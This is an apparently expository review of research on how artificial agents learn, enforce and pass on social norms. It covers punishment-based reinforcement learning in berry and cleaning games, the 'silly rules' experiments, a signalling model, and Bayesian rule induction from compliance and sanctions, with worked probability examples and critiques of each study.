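The groups varied widely around the average of just over half. Several came close to a field of a single colour, while others stayed mixed. The table of harvests shows that stopping at the average would have added few berries, so the groups near a single colour probably account for most of the extra harvest. Most of the change in planting happened within the first 100 million steps. After that, a few groups shifted slightly, and one fell back into complete free-riding.

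In Allelopathic Harvest, these agents zapped about as often per episode as ordinary learners did, and in the cleaning game they zapped more often, so the higher returns did not come from zapping less. Vinitsky and colleagues conclude that the agents did better because they used their zaps differently.

In Henrich and Boyd's model, punishment falls once nearly everyone complies, so it is surprising that the number did not fall here. The pseudoreward may explain the difference, because it gives agents a reason to zap disapproved agents as long as a few remain. Agents would also keep zapping each other to win contested berries or apples.

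All this punishment takes away a lot of points. In an even field, an average agent earns about 10 points in 1,000 steps, and a single second hit takes away all of them. Going from an even field to an all-red one earns the whole group about 390 more points per 1,000 steps, so 39 second hits in that time would cancel the benefit. The CNM groups came out ahead, so they evidently had fewer second hits than that, but it is impossible to tell from the number of zaps alone how many were second hits.

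A group might do better still if nobody could zap. When Köster and colleagues disabled the zapper in their version of the game, agents settled on one colour more thoroughly. Their zapper worked differently, removing the target for 200 steps on the first hit. Eating also did not turn an agent grey in their version, so an agent that had stopped planting looked the same as one still planting, and punishers would have had trouble aiming at free-riders. Vinitsky and colleagues' comparison is good evidence that coordinated punishment works better than uncoordinated punishment in these games, but they did not run a group without zappers, so it does not show whether either is better than no punishment.

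### Who takes the zaps

For punishment to teach a reinforcement learner anything, one kind of behaviour has to attract more zaps than another. Vinitsky and colleagues measured this with two quantities that they call teaching signals:

- signal 1 = log *P*(zapped | grey) − log *P*(zapped | leading colour)
- signal 2 = log *P*(zapped | second colour) − log *P*(zapped | leading colour)

Signal 1 measures how much an agent would reduce its risk by giving up free-riding and planting what most others plant. Signal 2 measures how much an agent would increase its risk by switching from the most common colour to the second most common. A value of zero means the choice makes no difference to the agent's risk.

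The probabilities come from Bayes' rule, which here amounts to comparing each colour's share of the zaps with its share of the population. Suppose that red is the leading colour, green comes second, and agents fire 100 zaps:

| Target's colour | Share of population | Zaps received | Zaps relative to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 20% | 40 | 2.0 |
| Red | 70% | 35 | 0.5 |
| Green | 10% | 25 | 2.5 |

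Red agents receive many zaps only because there are so many of them. A grey agent is four times as likely as a red one to be a target, so signal 1 is log 4, or 1.39. A green agent is five times as likely, so signal 2 is log 5, or 1.61.

In Allelopathic Harvest, both signals were stronger among CNM agents than among ordinary learners, and the difference was clearer for signal 2. An earlier version of the paper also gives results for the cleaning game, where the extra risk of free-riding was noisier and became visible only later in training.

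Signal 1 works against the game's free-riding problem, and signal 2 helps with its start-up problem. Signal 2 does this by penalising agents that have done as much work as anyone else but planted the wrong colour of berry, such as a green agent in a red group. Since signal 2 changed more, the CNM may have helped these groups mainly by getting them to agree on a colour and only secondarily by getting them to work.

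Selfish zaps near food would raise signal 1 even in a group with no norm. But they would raise it among ordinary learners too, so they cannot easily explain why the signal was stronger among CNM agents.

### Groups that settled on blue

Some CNM groups planted mostly blue berries. Vinitsky and colleagues attribute this to chance early in training. If agents happen to plant a lot of blue while still acting almost at random, and also punish free-riders, the classifiers learn to classify blue agents as approved, and the group then plants more blue.

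The table of harvests shows that agents earn more than twice as much from an all-blue field as from an evenly split one, but a third less than from an all-red one. The group does not switch from blue to red, even though doing so would double the income of the eight agents that prefer red and leave the other eight no worse off, since they get 1 point per berry either way.

Much of the blue fields' stability comes from how the berries grow, so this result is not clear evidence for the theory that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour. A lone red patch in a blue field grows about 380 times more slowly than a blue patch, so an agent that planted one would gain almost nothing even if nobody zapped it for turning red. Punishment may have helped the group to reach blue, but the growth rule alone would discourage agents from switching to another colour. Some of the blue fields still drifted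 slightly late in training, perhaps because no agent preferred blue.

Which colour wins may not depend only on chance. Köster and colleagues found that when they made one berry colour brighter than the rest, equally sized groups tended to converge on it, because bright objects have a larger effect on the agents' visual networks. Vinitsky and colleagues do not report testing whether something similar favoured blue.

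### Changing one part at a time

Vinitsky and colleagues tested which features of the CNM matter by changing them one at a time. They ran each variant ten times in the cleaning game, which has fewer agents and takes less computing time.

In one variant, the classifier kept learning throughout training, and collective return rose sharply early on, then quickly decayed. Two causes have been suggested, forgetting and stray shots at cooperative agents. Both fit this pattern, and the experiment does not distinguish between them. A natural next step would be to check whether the late classifiers had started to approve of grey agents or to disapprove of working ones.

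There is little evidence about when to stop the classifiers. Vinitsky and colleagues tried two stopping points in the cleaning game and only one in Allelopathic Harvest. The paper's main text gives the Allelopathic Harvest stopping point as 50 million steps, but the appendix gives 100 million both in a table and in its account of how the researchers chose the value, so 100 million is probably correct. The difference matters because most of the change in planting happened in the first 100 million steps. If the classifiers stopped at 100 million steps, they were still following the group's behaviour throughout that period.

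In another variant, Vinitsky and colleagues changed the cleaning game's pseudorewards from a bonus of 1 and a penalty of 2 to 0.9 for both. Returns fell slightly but remained above those of ordinary learners, so the norm component does not depend on the two-to-one ratio. The change also made selfish zapping profitable, since an agent could now lose 0.9 for an unapproved zap and gain an apple worth 1. The drop in returns could be due to either the new ratio or the smaller penalty, since both changed together.

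### Public and local sanctions

The remaining variant most directly tests what agents gain from seeing others punished. Leibo and colleagues (2026) argue that standard reinforcement-learning models do not easily explain how people learn norms by observation. The CNM avoids this problem by using a separate classifier to learn norms from the whole group's record of sanctions. In this variant, Vinitsky and colleagues trained each agent's classifier only on sanctions from that agent's own experience.

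These groups did better than ordinary learners but worse than groups with public sanctions. Even a narrow view of who gets punished therefore helped, though less than a complete one.

The paper does not make entirely clear how much information the "local" learners had. Its text refers to sanctions that each agent directly observed, which would include a neighbour's punishment, while the results caption refers to "private" sanctions that the agent itself experienced. In an earlier version of the paper, after an agent was zapped, its classifier received the scene as the punisher had seen it. If the final experiment worked the same way, the "local" learners still had the punisher's view, which a real target would have to imagine.

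Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that local sanctions worked less well because each classifier had far fewer examples, which may have made the norm it learned noisier. The public record may also have helped by giving all agents the same examples. Agents that learn from separate experiences may reach different conclusions about what the group forbids and then punish different things, which is the coordination problem that Hadfield and Weingast's two buyers faced. One could separate these explanations by giving each agent as many examples as the public record contains, but drawing them from a different set of events for each agent. If these groups still did worse than groups with a public record, then sharing the same examples would matter as well as having more of them.

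All the agents in these experiments learned together from the start, so the results do not show whether newcomers would pick up an existing norm, as Leibo and colleagues conjectured. Agapiou and colleagues built a suitable test for Allelopathic Harvest, in which four agents that prefer red join twelve that habitually plant green. The four do best by going along with the twelve. CNM agents would probably find this hard. An agent trained in a red group would arrive with a frozen classifier that still marked green planters as disapproved, and it would have learned to zap them.

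## Taboos on poisonous and harmless berries

The agents in Vinitsky and colleagues' games had to settle on a norm while they were still learning how to punish and how to avoid punishment. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) removed the need to settle on a norm by writing the rules into a game themselves. They also rewarded agents for punishing violators. Their experiment can therefore show only how agents learn to enforce and obey existing norms, not where norms come from. Oddly, for part of the training, groups with a pointless rule against eating a harmless food received more reward than groups without it.

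### A cost that arrives too late

Eight agents move around a field of 33 by 12 squares and eat berries of 24 colours. Each agent sees up to seven squares in every direction. A berry is worth 4 points, and berries grow back so fast that agents hardly compete for them. Pink berries are poisonous. Starting 100 steps after an agent eats one, each berry it eats gives 1 point instead of 4. Nothing in the agent's view shows that it is poisoned.

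To avoid the poison, an agent has to work out which of its earlier actions caused a later gain or loss, which is called a credit assignment problem. If it eats a berry every five steps, then by the time its reward drops it has eaten about 20 more berries and perhaps exchanged fire with a neighbour, and nothing identifies the pink berry as the cause.

Agents discount later rewards by 1% per step, so a loss 100 steps away still counts for 37% of its size. At this rate of eating, a pink berry brings in 4 points but leads to later losses worth about 22 points at the moment of the bite. Avoiding pink berries is therefore better even after discounting, so discounting does not explain why agents eat them. The training method probably makes this harder to learn, because each agent learns from stretches of 100 steps, the same length as the delay, and a bite and the first devalued berry almost never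 fall in the same stretch.

A taboo shortens the gap between eating a berry and being penalised for it. An agent changes colour as soon as it eats a pink berry. The other agents see this, and any of them can fire a "punishing beam" that takes 35 points from the agent. If the beam hits ten steps after the bite, the agent has eaten only two other berries since. The penalty is also a single sharp loss, which is easier to connect to a cause than a lasting drop in income.

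### Three sets of rules

Köster and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, no berry is taboo. In the "important rule" condition, pink berries are taboo. In the "silly rule" condition, pink berries and one harmless colour are taboo. A silly rule is an enforced norm whose content has no direct effect on anyone's welfare, like many rules about dress or greetings. Researchers also invent such rules to test language models, as in *Reading the Room* (2026), because they are unlikely to appear in the model's training data.

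An agent that eats a taboo berry stays marked until another agent punishes it, but it cannot see its own mark. *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2021), an earlier manuscript of the study, explains that the mark is hidden from the agent because an agent that saw itself change colour would have no credit assignment problem to solve.

Firing the beam successfully at another agent costs the punisher 20 points. If the target is marked, the punisher gets 35 points back.

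| Target | Punisher | Target's loss | Effect on the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Unmarked | −20 | −35 | −55 |

An agent that ignored marks would break even only if four in every seven of its targets were marked, so it has to learn to tell marked agents from unmarked ones. Once it can, punishing a marked agent is worth nearly four berries. The first hit removes the mark, so only one agent can collect the reward. This gives agents a reason to reach a violator first, the reverse of second-order free-riding, in which agents leave punishment to others.

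The game also determines in every case who has broken a rule, whereas CNM agents had to learn to judge this with a classifier. Köster and colleagues compare the game's arrangement to medieval Iceland, where a "law speaker" could publicly label an act unlawful but left enforcement to ordinary citizens, who had to shun an outlaw and could take his property.

The agents also do not face the usual free-rider problem. Food is plentiful and the poison harms only the agent that eats it, so each agent benefits from avoiding pink berries whatever the others do. It needs the group only to punish its mistakes promptly.

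### Learning to punish before learning to obey

Köster and colleagues trained 15 populations under each of the two sets of taboos and five populations with no rules, for about a billion steps each. Each population had 12 agents with separate neural networks, and eight agents chosen at random played in each 1,000-step episode.

Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poison, and the time they spent poisoned did not fall. It fell quickly in both conditions with taboos. Once the early learning was over, the groups with taboos also earned more than the groups without them, even after subtracting all points lost to punishment. Agents without a taboo could also fire the beam, but they never gained from it and soon learned not to. They therefore closely resemble a group without punishment, which Vinitsky and colleagues' experiments did not include.

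In the groups with taboos, the agents first stopped firing at unmarked agents, which lost everyone points. Then they got better at hitting marked ones, and the number of successful punishments rose steeply. Only after this did they start to avoid taboo berries. Punishments then declined along with violations, because in these groups no one can earn 15 points by punishing an agent that keeps to the rules. Henrich and Boyd's model predicts this decline, which did not appear in the CNM groups.

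Groups with the silly rule had two taboo colours instead of one, so at first they ate more taboo berries and punished more than groups with only the important rule. Both behaviours then declined faster in the silly-rule groups. Late in training, these groups punished less, ate fewer taboo berries in total even though twice as many were available, and spent less time poisoned.

Köster and colleagues divided training into ten equal periods and compared earnings in each. The silly-rule groups earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth (*p* = 0.0005, 0.003 and 0.022), and the first two differences remain significant after correcting for ten comparisons. The test statistics imply gaps of about 1.4, 1.2 and 0.9 standard deviations, measured against the variation between populations. These gaps are large but lasted for less than a third of training.

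### Is it practice?

Köster and colleagues attribute the result to a difference between learning to enforce rules and learning to follow them. Chasing and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whichever berry that agent ate, but learning to avoid green berries doesn't teach an agent to avoid pink ones. If agents eat at random and all colours are equally common, one berry in 24 leads to a mark under the important rule, and one in 12 once the silly rule is added. Agents therefore get twice as many early chances to learn that firing at a marked agent earns a reward. As they get better at punishing, punishment becomes faster and more certain, which makes it easier for the punished agents to work out what they did wrong.

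If this is right, populations that punish a lot early on should spend less time poisoned later. Köster and colleagues compared punishment in the first fifth of training with time poisoned in the second fifth. Among the 15 populations with only the important rule, the correlation was −0.79. Among the 15 with the silly rule, it was −0.39, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.15). The 2021 manuscript had reported −0.50 for the same comparison, with *p* just above 0.05. The relation is weakest in the condition it should help explain, possibly because all the silly-rule populations punished a lot early on and were seldom poisoned later, which leaves little variation to correlate.

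They also tested agents one at a time. At 20 points in training, they copied each agent into a room containing only a berry or a marked agent and timed how long it took to eat the berry or fire, up to 30 steps. The agents did not learn during these tests. Agents from silly-rule populations were quicker to punish the marked agent and more reluctant to eat the pink berry. The correlation between early punishing and later avoidance was −0.86 with the important rule alone and −0.46 with the silly rule added.

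The tests in the empty room help rule out the explanation that agents avoided poison merely because other agents kept getting in their way. But some populations may still learn faster than others, for instance because of lucky starting weights, and so both punish and avoid poison sooner without the punishing causing the avoidance. Comparing the two conditions avoids that problem, since Köster and colleagues decided which populations had the silly rule. However, besides giving agents more practice at punishing, the silly rule also gives them more experience of being punished, and it might make them warier of berries in general.

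One could separate these possibilities by occasionally marking agents at random instead of adding a second taboo. Punishers would still get extra practice, but no agent would learn to avoid a harmless berry. If poisoning still fell faster than under the important rule alone, practice at enforcing would be the likely cause.

The conference summary of the first version, *Silly Rules Improve the Capacity of Agents to Learn Stable Enforcement* (2020), reports further experiments in which the silly rule raised earnings more when there were more colours of berry, when the poison took longer to act and when the group was larger. The result for colours fits the practice account well, because a single taboo produces fewer violations to practise on when there are more colours. A longer delay makes agents depend more on punishment to learn about the poison, so better punishers should matter more.

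It is harder to explain why larger groups gain more from a second taboo. They already contain more violators, so their members would seem to need the extra practice less. Köster and colleagues suggest that agents in larger groups are closer to marked agents and see more violations and punishments. That would explain why larger groups learn to enforce faster, but it is less clear why it would make a second taboo more useful to them.

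### When the extra rule costs too much

The silly rule has to pay for itself. For agents that eat a berry every five steps, its net effect on the group's earnings is roughly

0.6*T* − 20*M* − 55*U* − *F*

where *T* is the number of steps of poisoning it prevents, *M* and *U* are the extra punishments of marked and unmarked agents, and *F* is the food that agents miss by avoiding a harmless berry. With so many other berries around, *F* should be small. One extra punishment of a marked agent cancels the benefit of about 33 steps without poison, and one misdirected punishment cancels about 92.

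Early in training, *M* is high and *T* is low, because agents are punishing each other and have not yet learned to avoid anything. Midway through, the silly-rule groups avoid the poison much better than the others and earn more. Later the other groups partly catch up. The silly-rule groups still spend less time poisoned, but they no longer earn significantly more. Köster and colleagues suggested in 2020 that maintaining the useless rule might cancel the gain, or that agents might be avoiding poison inefficiently, by moving more slowly. In the 2021 manuscript they called these drawbacks "a strong counterweight" to the usefulness of silly rules in the real world.

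So the extra taboo mainly helps a group that is still learning to enforce its rules. Membership was fixed in this experiment. A group that kept taking in untrained agents might stay longer in the middle stage, where the taboo helps, but these experiments didn't test this.

Köster and colleagues acknowledge that a benefit to the group would not by itself explain why human societies have so many silly rules. People may keep these rules to show that they belong to a group, or because they cannot tell which inherited customs matter. For example, many cultures that live on maize soak it in an alkaline solution, often without knowing that this prevents long-term harm to health. Anyone who dropped every custom that seemed pointless would drop this one too. Silly rules can also appear without punishment, as they did among the simulated agents in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via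 Bayesian Rule Induction*.

### Silly rules as a sign that the group enforces its norms

Two members of the same team earlier co-wrote *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2019), which argues that silly rules have a different benefit, letting people see whether their group enforces its norms at all.

One example comes from ethnographers who studied the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. On nine trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine, and they shot most of their game with a shotgun. They fletch their arrows only with dark feathers. One man uses bright feathers and makes his arrows far too long, and the others mock him. The mockery shows that using dark feathers is a rule and not just a habit, and that the Awá are still willing to hold each other to their rules.

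In the model, members of a group know all its rules but not how many of their fellow members are willing to punish. They meet in random pairs. One becomes the potential victim and the other a bystander, and an outsider decides whether to break a rule. Members who are willing to punish give up a small amount *c* at every meeting to signal their willingness. The outsider obeys if the bystander is a punisher and breaks the rule otherwise. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 point when the outsider obeys and loses 1 when he does not. If the rule is silly, the outsider's choice does not affect the victim's score. Before each meeting, a member can leave the group for good and receive zero from then on.

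Membership is worthwhile only if more than half of the members are punishers, and the threshold is somewhat higher for members who spend resources on signaling. Each meeting gives a member one more observation of how common punishers are, and the member risks no loss if the meeting is governed by a silly rule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that silly meetings add to the important ones rather than replace them. If nine meetings in ten are silly, a member gets ten observations for every important meeting, compared with one if there were no silly meetings.

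If signalling is free, more silly rules are always better. Let *d* be the share of meetings governed by silly rules. In the proof, a member stays for 1/√(1 − *d*) meetings and then decides whether to leave. The average number of important meetings in that time is √(1 − *d*). With *d* at 0.9999, the member sees 100 signals and faces an average of 0.01 important meetings. As *d* approaches 1, the member learns the share of punishers almost perfectly and risks almost nothing.

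Signalling changes this because it uses up points. If 60% of members are punishers, each participant gains an average of 0.1 points from an important meeting, since a member is the victim half the time and then expects to gain 0.2. The table shows how many points a punisher loses to signalling for every important meeting.

| Share of silly meetings | Meetings per important one | Paid if *c* = 0.02 | Paid if *c* = 0.0005 |
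|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.0005 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.005 |

When signaling carries the higher loss, a punisher in a group with 90% silly meetings loses 0.20 to gain 0.10 and does better to leave. When enough punishers leave, membership stops being worthwhile for the rest as well. Silly rules bring only losses to members who already trust their group. In simulations of 1,000 groups of 100 members who were already fairly sure how many punishers there were, groups with many silly rules collapsed more often as the loss from signaling grew.

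Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then made the members less certain. Members still correctly guessed that 60% of the group were punishers, but this guess now had the weight of only two observations instead of 50, so meeting one non-punisher lowered it to 40%. After ten important meetings, a member of a group with no silly rules has about a 17% chance of wrongly believing that punishers are in the minority. If 90% of meetings are silly, the member has seen 100 signals by then, and the chance is about 2%. In the simulations where signals reduced members' payoffs only slightly, about three quarters of the groups with 90% silly meetings still existed after 250 important meetings per member, with 50 members on average. Where silly rules were rarer, the surviving groups had lost most of their members.

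The same information helps people leave a group that has stopped working. When only 40% of members were punishers, groups with many silly rules broke up after a few important meetings, while groups with fewer lingered and their members kept losing points. Breaking up is a good outcome here because everyone does better outside the group.

In this model, the outsider reads the signals and behaves accordingly, so nobody punishes or has to learn how to. The benefit comes entirely from knowing whom to expect. In the berry game, by contrast, agents improve only because violations and punishments happen. The two studies also distinguish silly rules from important ones differently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule important when one person's compliance directly benefits somebody else. By that definition, even the taboo on poisonous berries would be silly, because the poison harms only the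 agent that eats it.

Both arguments require that silly rules impose little burden, and both assume that enforcement carries over from one rule to another. In the berry game this is true by design, since a marked agent looks the same whichever taboo it broke, and punishing it earns the same reward. In the signalling model, a punisher always enforces every rule. Real people may be less consistent. If a village mocks people for wearing bright feathers but ignores theft, a newcomer who relied on the mockery would trust the village too much, and years of practice at mocking might not make anyone better at stopping thieves.

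A learner that treats every enforced rule alike can also go wrong when it cannot follow them all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would cut back equally on everything, when it should give up the silly rules first. But an artificial agent that ignored silly rules altogether might also do harm. The researchers ask what would happen if large numbers of self-driving cars joined human traffic and did not help enforce its pointless customs. Drivers would then have fewer chances to see whether others still cared about the rules, and might lose confidence in the important ones.

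## Inferring norms from behaviour, with and without punishment

A learner can infer norms without any punishment by noticing what people leave alone. If hungry villagers keep walking past a neighbour's apples, there is probably a rule against taking other people's apples. Ninell Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan built an artificial learner on this principle in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*. It learns without observing sanctions, so it provides a baseline for judging how much sanctions add.

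The learner assumes that everyone else may be following the same set of norms while pursuing their own interests. It can therefore pool its observations, so three villagers who each pass the apples once count as three observations of a single rule. The learner also doesn't have to work out what every other agent believes about the norms. It treats them all as if they knew the norms for certain, which is wrong when some of them are newcomers too.

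### Sixty-eight possible rules

The agents live among apple orchards beside a river. An agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 0.01 points for each action. Apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby and more slowly as the river gets dirtier, so a group that strips its orchards or neglects the river ends up with no apples. Coloured ground marks each agent's territory, and an agent's appearance shows whether it is a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian".

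Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan write every candidate norm as an explicit rule. A prohibition names an action and a result that the action must not have, such as moving onto a square that holds an apple and lies in another agent's territory. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, once the river is more than 30% dirty, a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps. They combined features of the world to generate 31 prohibitions and 37 obligations. Some would be useful, but others are odd, such as a ban on moving while facing east. One candidate is a duty to sanction violators, but none of the experienced agents in the experiments held it.

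To let norms affect behaviour, they extend the Markov game into what they call a norm-augmented Markov game. Each agent has a probability for every candidate norm, and in its own calculations it loses reward for breaking a norm that it believes in. With a single candidate, the reward for a step becomes

*R*′ = *R* − *P* × *C* × *v*

where *R* is the ordinary reward, *P* is the agent's current probability that the norm exists, *C* is the cost of a violation, and *v* is 1 if the step breaks the norm and 0 if it does not. For prohibitions *C* is 1, the same as the value of an apple. Taking an apple from another agent's territory is therefore worth 0.94 points to an agent that gives the prohibition a probability of 0.05, and −0.01 to an agent that is certain of it. Like the CNM's pseudoreward, this cost exists only inside the agent, but it supplies a motive to comply where the pseudoreward supplies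 a motive to enforce.

Considering every possible combination of 68 norms would take far too long, so the agents use shortcuts. In some experiments, an agent obeys every norm whose probability has reached 0.95 and ignores the rest. In others, it draws a set of norms at random according to their probabilities, obeys them for 10 or 15 steps, and then draws again. In both cases, it plans ahead using a ready-made model of the world. It collects apples without breaking the prohibitions until something triggers an obligation, and then turns to that obligation.

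### Evidence from compliance

Because the learner can plan, it can also work out what another agent would probably do if a given norm existed and what it would do otherwise. It updates its belief by Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × *P*(action if the norm exists) / *P*(action if it does not)

The learner starts with a probability of 0.05 for each candidate, which is odds of 1 to 19. The threshold of 0.95 is odds of 19 to 1, so the evidence has to multiply the odds by 361.

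In an invented example, an agent standing beside a neighbour's apple leaves it alone 90% of the time if there is a rule against taking it and 30% of the time if there isn't. Each time a learner sees an apple left alone, the odds it assigns to the rule existing triple. Over six such observations, the probability it assigns to the rule rises from 0.05 to 0.14, 0.32, 0.59, 0.81, 0.93 and 0.97.

A compliant act is stronger evidence of a norm when the alternative was more tempting. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan assume that an agent picks each action with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of that action's value. Suppose an agent that ignores later consequences can either take an apple worth 1 or walk on for nothing. With no norm, it walks on 27% of the time. If a norm cancels out the apple's value, it walks on 50% of the time. Seeing the agent walk on therefore multiplies the odds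 that the norm exists by only 1.86, and the learner needs ten such observations to pass 0.95. An agent with no apples in reach gives the learner no evidence about the norm.

### Evidence from sanctions

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that sanctions would fit into their framework, but they did not test this. To extend the invented example, suppose that when an agent takes a neighbour's apple, somebody punishes the agent 40% of the time if the norm exists and 1% of the time if it doesn't. A sanction is therefore forty times as likely if the norm exists. Seeing one sanction raises the learner's probability that the norm exists from 0.05 to 0.68, and seeing a second raises it to 0.99.

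That calculation leaves out the theft that came before the punishment, and a theft is a reason to doubt that the rule exists. In the example, an agent takes the apple 10% of the time if there is a rule and 70% of the time if there is none, so seeing a theft divides the odds that there is a rule by 7.

| What the learner sees | Effect on the odds | Number needed to go from 0.05 to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
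| An agent leaves the apple alone | × 3 | 6 |
| A sanction, without counting the theft | × 40 | 2 |
| A theft and the sanction that follows | × 5.7 | 4 |
| A theft that nobody punishes | ÷ 11.5 | Never gets there |

A punished theft is still better evidence than an apple left alone, but the advantage is much smaller than the factor of forty suggests. The last row also matters for groups with second-order free-riders. If such a group often lets thefts pass, a learner that expects it to punish 40% of the time will come to doubt a rule that most members keep.

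*A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, by Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016), had already combined both kinds of evidence. Its learner watched agents travel through a network of 35 points, where norms required or forbade certain points and moves. The learner assumed that members notice 99% of violations and punish 99% of those they notice, and that a punishment unrelated to norms has a 1% chance of occurring at any step. With these figures, a sanction after behaviour that would violate a norm is about 98 times more likely if the norm exists, and the absence of a sanction is about 50 times less likely.

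Their formula also accounts for the violation itself, by multiplying the odds by the share of behaviour the learner expects to ignore the norms. If that share is 1%, a punished violation multiplies the odds by 98 × 0.01, or 0.98, and leaves the learner's belief almost unchanged. If the share is 30%, the same event multiplies the odds by about 29. Sanctions are therefore most informative in groups whose members often break the rules.

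The experiments fit this. Cranefield and colleagues ran the learner with and without sanctions and found a more pronounced difference when agents ignored the norms 30% of the time than when they did so 1% of the time. With sanctions, more of the learner's own routes complied with the real norms, but it also avoided more routes that were perfectly acceptable, possibly because stray punishments had put it off them. (The paper's conclusion says that sanctions made the learner less likely to rule out acceptable routes, which contradicts its own results.)

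They also compared their Bayesian learner with two older methods, one based on sanctions and one based on compliance. After 20 observations with 30% violations, 67% of the Bayesian learner's routes complied with the norms, compared with 5% for the sanction-based method and none for the compliance-based one. Both older methods inferred so many rules that they rejected nearly every acceptable route. The comparison may favour the Bayesian learner, since the test norms took the form it was designed to recognise.

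All these calculations give a sanction the same weight whoever imposes it. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, model human observers who judge the punisher's motives at the same time as the act. For such an observer, a punishment by somebody who doesn't care about justice might be only slightly more likely if the act was wrong than if it wasn't, so the factor of forty would shrink towards one.

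### What 300 steps were enough to learn

In their main experiment, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put one learner among three experienced agents, who were certain of up to five norms and followed them. Each episode lasted 300 steps, and they ran each condition 13 times. They report recall, the share of the group's norms that the learner came to believe with probability at least 0.95, and precision, the share of the norms it believed that were among the group's norms.

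| Norms the group followed | Recall at step 75 | Recall at step 300 | Precision at step 75 | Precision at step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

With five norms, these averages imply that the learner ended up believing in about 13 rules, four real and nine false. At step 75 it had believed in only two or three, about half of them real. It therefore added roughly three real norms and seven false ones over the remaining 225 steps.

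Many of the false rules were near-duplicates. The list has seven versions of the cleaner's duty, with thresholds from 30% to 60% dirt, and a cleaner who follows the strictest version also follows the rest. A learner that weighed the rules against each other could drop the others because the 30% rule already explains everything. This learner judges each rule as if no other rule existed, which keeps the calculation manageable. Such duplicates do little harm, so the low precision makes the learner look worse than it is. Cranefield and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring the learner's behaviour instead of its list of rules.

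Other mistakes came from how the environment works. The learner often concluded that agents must not move when the river is more than 55% dirty, when the river seldom got that dirty because somebody always cleaned it. Sanctions would not help much here, because if nobody has occasion to break a rule, the learner never sees whether breaking it is punished. Sanctions might help when the learner misses a real norm. One of the five real norms obliges the farmer to pay its cleaner in apples, which requires running after the cleaner. The farmer often failed to do this, and after 300 steps the learner's average probability for the norm was only 0.4. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan explain that the learner mistook a duty that was hard to fulfil for one that did not exist. If others had scolded the farmer for paying late, the learner could have told the two apart.

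The group did better with the five norms than without them. Its total reward kept growing and few fields dried out, whereas without norms the fields dried out quickly. The cleaning duties had a large effect, and the limits on picking apples where few were left had little. But three of the four agents knew the norms from the start, so this is stronger evidence that the norms were useful than that learning them was.

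### Passing norms on

The CNM experiments left open whether newcomers would learn a norm that a group already has. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested this with six agents, two in each role. Three of the six knew the norms at the start. Each agent died after a fixed number of steps and was replaced by a child with the same role, which started out assigning each candidate norm a probability of 0.05.

A prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. All six agents followed it, so every newcomer had five others to learn from. Obligations were much less stable, even when agents lived for 600 steps. A new cleaner could learn the cleaner's duties only from the one other cleaner, and the whole group, including agents who had once followed the obligations, could forget them.

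Part of the trouble was how these agents handled uncertainty. They sampled a new set of norms every 10 steps, and an agent whose new sample left out an obligation abandoned it partway through. If an obligation took 30 steps, an agent 80% sure of it would keep to it through three samples only about half the time. Agents that saw it abandoned would become less sure the obligation existed and abandon it more often themselves. An agent that kept to an obligation until it was finished would probably pass it on more reliably.

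### Useless norms without any punishment

The same feedback can create norms. In another experiment, three learners began with no established norms to copy. Each of the 68 candidate rules had a probability of 0.05, so an agent drawing rules at random started out obeying three or four arbitrary ones at a time. The others saw this, became slightly more confident in those rules and drew them more often. In time all three agents agreed on certain norms, although nobody had enforced any of them.

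Many of the resulting norms were silly rules. Two of the most frequent norms were a ban on moving when the river is more than 55% dirty and a more useful duty for egalitarians to clean the river. The paper gives the frequency of each as 0.61%, but this is almost certainly a fraction, meaning eight of the 13 runs. By the same reading, agents in six runs agreed not to move while facing east.

In Boyd and Richerson's models, punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's model, the agents' built-in reluctance to break a norm has a similar effect, and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan expect that agents who thought more strategically about which norms to follow would settle on better ones. Li, Petruchik and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare*, wanted agents to learn medical protocols, where they considered silly norms unacceptable.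 They made the agents' beliefs change more gradually and had the agents try out candidate norms in a simulated clinic. These trials test whether a norm works, which observing compliance or punishment does not. The agents learned the two real protocols without becoming confident in any of 30 decoys.

### Why it learns so much faster

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan stress that their learner needs a few hundred steps where reinforcement learners need millions. The CNM's classifiers, for example, trained for 100 million steps in Allelopathic Harvest. The difference is real, but the two systems had different tasks. CNM agents started from coloured pictures and had to learn to walk, eat and aim, and to create a norm where none existed. The Bayesian learner could already plan, and it chose from a short list of rules that contained the right answers. It could not learn a rule that was missing from the list.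 There are about 10 million ways to pick five norms from 68, so the answers to 24 well-chosen yes-or-no questions would be enough to identify the right five.

The learner needs less experience but more computation, since it has to plan separately for every candidate norm to judge how likely each observed action was. One could test how much of the speed comes from Bayesian inference itself by giving a reinforcement learner the same 68 rules, along with agents that already know how to move, and counting only the experience it needs to tell which rules are in force.

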